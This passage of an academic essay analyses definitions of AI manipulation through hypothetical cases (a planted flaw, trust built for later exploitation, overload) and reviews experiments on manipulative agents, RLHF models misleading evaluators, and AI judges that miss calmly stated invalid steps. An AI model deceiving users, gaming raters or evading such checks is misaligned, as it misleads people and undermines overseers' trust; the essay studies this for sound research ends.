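The benefit to the agent can be a higher reward or a lower error score in training. Kenton and colleagues require this benefit to separate manipulation from mistakes, since designers can change what the system gains from but can't eliminate every error. Their definition is deliberately wide and does not require intent. They admit that it may cover sad stories, jokes and plot twists.

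Kenton and colleagues' definition is broad. If Ana's approval counts as a benefit, the trained-in error is manipulation, because she adopts a false belief and the system gains by it. The planted flaw, the false simplification and the year of trust-building also count, the last because it gives her a false belief about the system's good faith. Overload counts because the system wears her out until she stops deliberating. But the sound argument also benefits the system, and Ana accepted it without working through the reasons. Tarsney points out that an AI so trustworthy that people simply believe it might be said to bypass their deliberation. If so, the definition counts the sound argument as manipulation too.

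Klenk objects that a definition of this form inherits the false positives of every criterion in it. As a rough illustration, suppose each of three criteria wrongly flags 10% of innocent influences and misses 30% of manipulative ones, and that their errors are independent. A definition that joins them with "or" misses only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of the manipulative influences, but it flags 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 27%, of the innocent ones. The benefit condition removes some of these false positives, though not the sound argument. The errors are also unlikely to be independent when one person outmatches another, because the asymmetry itself can cause several criteria to fail on the same case.

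Klenk also objects on practical grounds. A disclaimer may work against hidden influence but do nothing against pressure, so a designer who wants to prevent "manipulation" would always have to say which kind. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* applies the point to law, where it is unclear why a single ban or punishment should apply to all forms of manipulation if they have nothing in common.

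Kenton and colleagues suggest that a second person, who isn't talking to the agent, might do the rating in training. This is a good way to catch charm or a guilt trip, since neither is aimed at the second person. It does little to catch the planted flaw, which both people would miss.

### A cluster with no sharp boundary

Cohen thinks the search for a definition is a mistake. In *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, a later chapter of his 2025 book, he treats manipulation as a cluster concept. It has ten criteria, none of them necessary, and an influence is closer to a typical case of manipulation the more of them it meets:

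- the kind of intention behind it;
- the intensity of that intention;
- getting into the target's head;
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability;
- bypassing or subverting rational control;
- lack of transparency;
- the effect on the target;
- whether the influencer acts for his own sake;
- making the target a pawn in a grand plan;
- a low baseline expectation of influence.

Cohen supports this with cases in which small details change the verdict. David hopes that Dina will bring a friend to a party. If Dina asks him whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her about the useful people she could meet there, Cohen thinks he doesn't manipulate her, despite his hidden motive. If David approaches Dina, knowing that she is interested in him, and gives her the same good reasons, Cohen thinks he does manipulate her. We couldn't tell from Gorin's four conditions that it matters who started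 the conversation.

Another case counts against Klenk's account. Michael has excellent career advice for Rachel and offers it for her sake. He plans to follow it himself, but he knows that Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his plans and speaks in a flat, unenthusiastic voice. Cohen says that Michael acts manipulatively. But Michael chose the flat voice to let Rachel respond to the reasons, so on Klenk's account he seems not to be manipulating her.

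On the cluster view, Ana's cases fall in a plausible order. Trust built for later use meets many of the criteria, because the system acts on a hidden plan in which she is a pawn. The planted flaw also ranks high, at least if the system designed it around what it expected her to miss. Cohen doesn't think every lie is manipulative. In his example, a grumpy man tells a stranger "No clue!" to avoid a conversation about the way to the market, without thinking about how the stranger's mind works. The trained-in error ranks much lower, since it involves no plan.

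On the false simplification, Cohen cites Maimonides, who wrote that a teacher must sometimes explain a hard theorem inaccurately so that pupils can first learn something easier. Cohen judges such teaching as a whole and does not consider it manipulative. This defense applies less well to Ana's system, which has no later lesson planned.

The table compares the accounts. Its column on semi-ideal conditions uses the amended version of Tarsney's definition, which also assumes that Ana can reason as well as the system can.

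| Case | Indifference, by function | Semi-ideal conditions plus ability | Kenton and colleagues | Cohen's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | No, if the system gives her reasons she can weigh | No | Yes, if trust bypasses deliberation | Hardly |
| Planted flaw | Yes | Only if selling is a mistake | Yes | Strongly |
| False simplification | Yes, unless the system chose it to help her understand | No | Yes | Somewhat |
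| Argument chosen for effect | Yes | No | Yes, if trust bypasses deliberation | Somewhat |
| Trained-in error | Yes | Only if selling is a mistake | Yes | Slightly |
| Trust built for later use | Yes, from the start | Only at the final claim, if it misleads her | Yes, from the start | Strongly |
| Overload | Yes | Only if she chooses worse as a result | Yes | Strongly |

A cluster account does not automatically inherit the false positives of its individual criteria, because meeting one criterion is never enough. But when the system reasons better than Ana, the same fact can count twice. She can't see into its reasoning or control how it affects her, even when it is honest, so a sound argument may count as both lacking transparency and bypassing her rational control, only because she is relying on a better reasoner. Cohen would say that we don't add up criteria mechanically, since he thinks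 we recognise manipulation by a kind of perception. That is plausible for David and Dina, whom we understand well. But Ana can't perceive any difference between the argument with the planted flaw and the sound one, so she would need to know what the system did before her perception could help.

Combining criteria therefore repairs some of the failures to recognise manipulation. Kenton and colleagues' definition covers threats and nagging that involve no trick, as well as the trained-in error, which the trickery account misses when error is judged by the system's own standard. But combining criteria does not improve the verdicts on the sound argument and its flawed twin. The two differ only in whether one step is valid and in what the system knew about that step, and of Kenton and colleagues' three causes, only the faulty mental state distinguishes them. Adding pressure does not change the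 verdicts, and adding bypassing, on the demanding reading, makes the sound argument count as manipulative too.

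## What experiments on AI influence measure, and how each account would score them

To count manipulative influences, an experimenter needs a definition she can apply to a transcript or a questionnaire. Researchers have looked for hidden aims, familiar tactics and false claims, and these methods can give very different counts for the same conversations. Six experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026, show how much the results depend on the method. None of them gave people a sound argument and a flawed version that they could not tell apart, so none tests the accounts on Ana's hardest cases. Some of them resemble the cases of overload, the trained-in error and the argument chosen for effect.

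### Hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, define manipulation as covert influence in pursuit of hidden objectives, often by exploiting the target's cognitive biases and emotional vulnerabilities. They had 233 people discuss either shopping decisions or emotional problems with an AI agent based on GPT-4o. One task was to choose a fitness tracker. The best option met the buyer's needs within the stated budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap tracker that might not exist, one with expensive features the buyer didn't need, and a low-priced one with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the agent for at least ten turns.

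A neutral version of the agent had instructions to help the user. A manipulative version had a harmful option to promote, and earned 100 points if the user came to prefer that option and none if the user preferred the best option. A third version had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics. In the shopping tasks, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent, 59.6% with the version that had the list of tactics, and 28.3% with the neutral one. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the manipulative agent and 35.8% for the neutral one. For emotional problems, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%.

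Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to sway people, without established tactics. But even the manipulative agent without the list of tactics had the user's personality profile and instructions to consider the vulnerabilities that go with it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hidden objective.

On the trickery account, both manipulative agents manipulated people throughout, because they let users believe that they were looking for the most suitable product. On the vulnerability account, an agent manipulated users wherever it played on their insecurities. The influence is harder to classify as manipulation on the bypassing account, because participants deliberated a fair amount, spending at least ten turns comparing four short descriptions. They also had little reason to distrust the agent. In the shopping tasks, only 13.2% of those who talked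 to the manipulative agent without the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

If a hidden aim is enough for manipulation, every reply from these agents counts. A definition that required invented facts would count only 3.9% of the shopping replies from the agent with the list, the share in which it fabricated information. That agent created a false sense of urgency in 3.0% of its shopping replies, and its most common tactic, at 29.8%, was making the user feel good.

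*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that named the model's tactics and incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than other participants' did. On the view that manipulation must be hidden, the remaining 22% of the shift was no longer manipulation, although the model was using the same tactics for the same end. The interface could name those tactics because they were familiar ones, such as flattery and scarcity, but it could not have identified an invalid step deep in a long argument unless somebody had already found it.

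### Google DeepMind's definitions and its checklist

Google DeepMind has published both a definition of manipulation and a method for measuring it. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) call an AI system's output manipulative if it (1) is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do, (2) works by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information, and (3) is likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making.

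This definition combines all three accounts and does not mention intention, so it can cover the trained-in error. The sound argument counts as rational persuasion, because El-Sayed and colleagues include any output that offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, even if the person can't check it. The company's 2026 paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, added the scrutiny test for rational persuasion, which the sound argument fails. It also requires manipulation to be deliberate, which excludes the trained-in error if nothing in the system registers the fault.

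The 2026 evaluation tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in nine studies of public policy, investment and health supplements. In one condition the researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another they gave it the covert goal without that instruction and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. People in the control group read cards that argued for one side.

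An AI judge then searched the model's replies about public policy for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- blaming or denigrating an out-group;
- making people doubt the sources around them;
- making people doubt their own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

The list of cues does not follow any one account. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, as it would on the trickery account. An appeal to guilt counts even if the guilt is deserved, so the list would include a reply that is innocent on the trickery account. No cue covers an invalid inference, so the planted flaw would score zero if the system wrote its 400 pages in a calm tone.

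The share of the study's replies that count as manipulative depends on the definition. If manipulation means pursuing a covert goal, every reply from both versions of the model counts. If it means using one of the eight cues, 30.3% of replies count when the model had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8% when it had only the goal. The share also depends on whether replies or whole conversations are counted. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If the cues were spread randomly across replies, about 84% of five-reply conversations with the first version would contain at least one cue, and about 37% with the second.

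The researchers also recorded whether people who were neutral or already leaning the model's way moved at least halfway to full agreement. On public policy, 56% did so with the version instructed to manipulate, 55% with the other version, and 47% with the cards. The instructed version used the cues more than three times as often as the other but had almost no extra effect. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change of mind. On investments, the gap between the two versions was larger, at 49% against 42%, with 17% for the cards.

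The control group also poses a problem, because its cards gave only the considerations that favoured one side. Under Noggle's ideal for attention, steering people by withholding relevant facts can be manipulation, so the study may have been comparing one manipulation with another. In the health studies, the cards strengthened 58% of beliefs, while the model that had only a goal strengthened 50%.

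The counts are also least reliable where the accounts disagree. The AI judge labeled 95% of clear cases correctly, but on a harder set with many borderline replies it matched people's labels only 57% of the time. Experts who reviewed some of the hard cases agreed only slightly with the judge, and agreed with laypeople no more than chance would predict.

### Persuasion by volume

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measures persuasion, not manipulation. The researchers had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and compared the change in people's opinions with a control group's. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more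 opinion change, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. Tailoring the conversation to the individual never added more than one point.

In the conditions estimated to be most persuasive, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes, too short for anyone to check 22 claims, so this is the closest thing to overload in the experimental literature.

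It still isn't quite overload, because in Ana's case the volume is meant to stop her checking, whereas the models in this study may have persuaded people simply by giving them more reasons. One finding counts against that innocent explanation. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, and across the study the number of false claims made no detectable difference after controlling for the total number of claims. People seem to have responded to the number of claims and hardly at all to their quality. We would expect this if they weren't checking, but they might not have checked five claims either. To test whether volume prevents checking, a researcher could plant an error that people usually spot and see whether they spot it less often as the number of claims rises.

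*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of claims a persuader makes accounts for much of AI's advantage over humans and also predicts which humans are more persuasive. If making many claims were manipulative in itself, a well-informed person who talks fast would be a manipulator.

Hackenburg and colleagues also built a system that comes very close to choosing arguments for their effect. They trained a program on earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the program picked the one with the greatest predicted effect, regardless of whether it was true. With open-source models, this added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

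The indifference account counts every reply picked in this way as manipulative, including the accurate ones. The trickery account, applied by the system's own standard, counts a reply's content as manipulative only if the chatbot took some of it to be false or misleading. Across the whole study, 81% of claims were accurate. If roughly the same share of claims in the picked replies is accurate, the two accounts differ on at least four claims in five.

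### One model, arguing for truth and for falsehood

The matched-pair argument requires two influences that seem alike to the person but differ in soundness. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to testing such a pair. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it, at random. The researchers allowed the model to lie. Another AI system fact-checked the theories and rated 91% of them false.

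With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. People in the group it was misleading rated its arguments higher than the other group did, were more likely to say that it had told them something new, and thought it no more biased. An account that looks only at the target's thinking therefore has little evidence for telling the two groups apart, and that evidence favors the misleading arguments. In a version of the experiment with the model's safeguards removed, though, large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

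On the trickery account, the two groups differ if the model knew that it was saying false things. The experiments offer some evidence that it did. When GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, 22.8% of its checkable claims were plainly false. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the figure fell to 5.9%. The model could evidently tell most of the false claims from the true ones, but it used them anyway when it wasn't given that instruction. This comparison applies the system's own standard using only its outputs, whereas a probe for deception examines its internals.

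The instruction also cut the model's power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that fabrication added nothing. The results probably differ because most political positions have plenty of true facts in their favour, while a false conspiracy theory has few, so a model barred from lying soon runs short of material.

After the instruction, the model still argued for mostly false theories, but now with mostly true claims, which makes the result a good test of definitions of manipulation. Manipulation fell by about three-quarters if we count false claims, but hardly at all if we count attempts to produce a belief that the influencer takes to be false. The second count seems right to me only if the model took the theories themselves to be false, which its skill at picking out false claims suggests but doesn't prove.

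*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 1,242 participants, of whom 888 took a ten-question quiz with a bonus for correct answers. Most of the quiz takers talked to a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for success. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers went along with Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. The figures for human persuaders were 85.1% and 35.4%.

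Many participants would have known the answer anyway, so the gap does not show that they saw through bad arguments. Persuaders who meant to mislead always argued for the wrong answer, so the design does not separate a persuader's aim from the truth of the answer it argued for. On the trickery account, only the persuaders who meant to mislead were manipulating anyone. On the indifference account, a persuader who argued for the right answer may also have been manipulating people, if it would have used any argument that earned the point.

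### Errors that come from training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for persuasive errors that nobody had intended. They trained small language models with rewards meant to imitate human approval. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program.

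After the training, people approved more of the models' work, but the work was hardly more often correct. In one version of the question task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented statistics that sounded authoritative. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tried, so the students could neither read the code nor find its errors.

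In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the set-up. In the question task, the software cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The program that scored the answers was never given the passages. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward by getting worse. They did not repeat the tests on people. They accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

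The original results are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary training produces persuasive errors. They may be a better guide to Ana's situation, because a scorer that cannot see the passage is in the same position as a person who rates arguments she cannot follow. Training improved the answers once the scorer could see the evidence, which fits the idea that persuasive errors arise mainly where raters cannot check the evidence. The support is weak, though, because the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall when Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the cuts.

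The accounts differ on these errors in the same way they differ on the trained-in error. Under the indifference account, these errors are the clearest manipulation in any of the six experiments.

### The verdicts side by side

In the table, deference for good second-order reasons counts as a use of reason, and whether influence is trickery depends on the system's own standard. The last column shows what would have to count as a vulnerability.

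| Study | People | Definition or measure | Bypassing | Trickery | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | 233 | Hidden aims, biases and emotional weaknesses | No, on the whole | Yes | Yes, where the agent played on insecurity |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | 10,101 | Deliberately getting round reason, measured by eight cues | Only if a cue crowded out thought | Yes, if the model hid a one-sided aim | Yes, for appeals to fear and guilt |
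| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Persuasion only | Only if volume stopped people checking | Where the model knew a claim was false | Limited time or stamina |
| Costello and colleagues | 3,996 | Change in belief in a conspiracy theory | No | Yes, when arguing for a theory it took to be false | Inability to check evidence on the spot |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,242 | Arguing for a right or wrong answer | No | Yes, when arguing for the wrong answer | Ignorance of the answer |
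| Wen and colleagues | 45 evaluators | Unintended misleading | No | No, if nothing registered the error | Limited time |

The bypassing column is nearly empty because almost everyone in these experiments thought about what the AI system told them. On the strictest reading of bypassing, which requires people to assess the first-order reasons for themselves, the column would have many more entries, but some would be innocent influences, including many of the conversations in which GPT-4o talked people out of conspiracy theories.

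### What the participants could have worked out

These studies involve little capability asymmetry between the AI and the person. The products and coping strategies in the study by Sabour and colleagues came with short, plain descriptions, and the agents relied on charm, flattery, diversion and guilt. Google DeepMind's cues are just as familiar. Each political claim in Hackenburg and colleagues' study was simple, but there were too many to check. The invented evidence about conspiracy theories was hard to check during the conversation, but people could understand what was wrong with it once a second conversation explained the problem. After that correction, people misled by standard GPT-4o believed the theory slightly less than they had at the start.

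The quiz in Liu and colleagues' study contained trivia, illusions and forecasts, and participants were not allowed to search the web. Only the forecasts resemble Ana's question about the next thirty years, but the main figures combine them with the other questions.

Wen and colleagues come closest, but their participants were limited by time rather than ability. They had three minutes with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read. The researchers knew which answers were correct because other people had worked them out without a time limit. Any experiment that relies on human experts for its answers can only include arguments that some human can evaluate.

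### A design that would separate the accounts

Machine-checked mathematics could let a researcher know which of two arguments is flawed even if she can't follow either. She could start from proofs in Lean, the language of the Riemann hypothesis proof, and alter one step in each so that the checker rejects it. A model could write both versions in prose, and participants would decide how much of a cash bonus to stake on the conclusion. They would first see the model's true record on other questions, so that they had some basis for deferring to it.

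The experimenter would have to confirm that her participants could not tell the flawed arguments from the sound ones. She could pay other people from the same pool well, give them plenty of time, and ask them to pick out the flawed version in each pair. She would keep only the pairs on which they did no better than guessing. With 200 attempts at a pair, guessers would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. She would also have to remove flattery, alarm and urgency from the text, or she would be measuring their effects instead.

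An experiment has to vary the system's aim separately from the soundness of the argument. One program could search a pool of sound arguments for the one that best explains why the conclusion holds, and another could pick the one with the greatest predicted effect, as Hackenburg and colleagues' program did. Where both pick the same argument, two groups of people read the same words, chosen for different reasons. The flawed arguments could differ in whether the system would reject the altered step. Where it would accept the step, it would offer the argument because similar ones had won approval in training.

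Suppose that 100 people receive each of the four kinds of argument.

| Account | Which arguments count as manipulation | Out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing, first-order reasons only | All | 400 |
| Bypassing, second-order reasons allowed | None | 0 |
| Bypassing, whole chain | All except the sound argument picked to explain | 300 |
| Trickery, the system's own standard | Flawed, and the system rejects the step | 100 |
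| Trickery, an objective standard | Both kinds of flawed argument | 200 |
| Vulnerability, if being outmatched counts | Flawed, and the system rejects the step | 100 |
| Vulnerability, only biases, emotions and circumstances | None | 0 |
| Indifference | All except the sound argument picked to explain | 300 |

If the preparation worked, people in all four groups would stake about the same amount and answer any questionnaire in much the same way. The experiment could show whether a proposed measure of manipulation picks out the arguments it should, though not which definition of manipulation is correct. An AI judge that looks for guilt and urgency would presumably flag none of the arguments, and a developer who relied on it would report a manipulation rate of zero.

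Studying trust built for later use would require a longer experiment. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude became less persuasive as the questions went on, and by then people had received some of its bad advice. A system building trust would avoid this by being right until the question that mattered. The researcher could give everyone weeks of accurate advice, then have half the advisers make a false final claim that nobody could check. She could measure how many people accepted it, but she could not tell from their behaviour in the earlier weeks whether the manipulation had already begun.

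Any such experiment would also have to undo its effects. The corrections to the conspiracy theories worked because people could follow them. If an argument were too hard for participants to follow, the researcher could tell them which step was invalid, but they would have to take her word for it.
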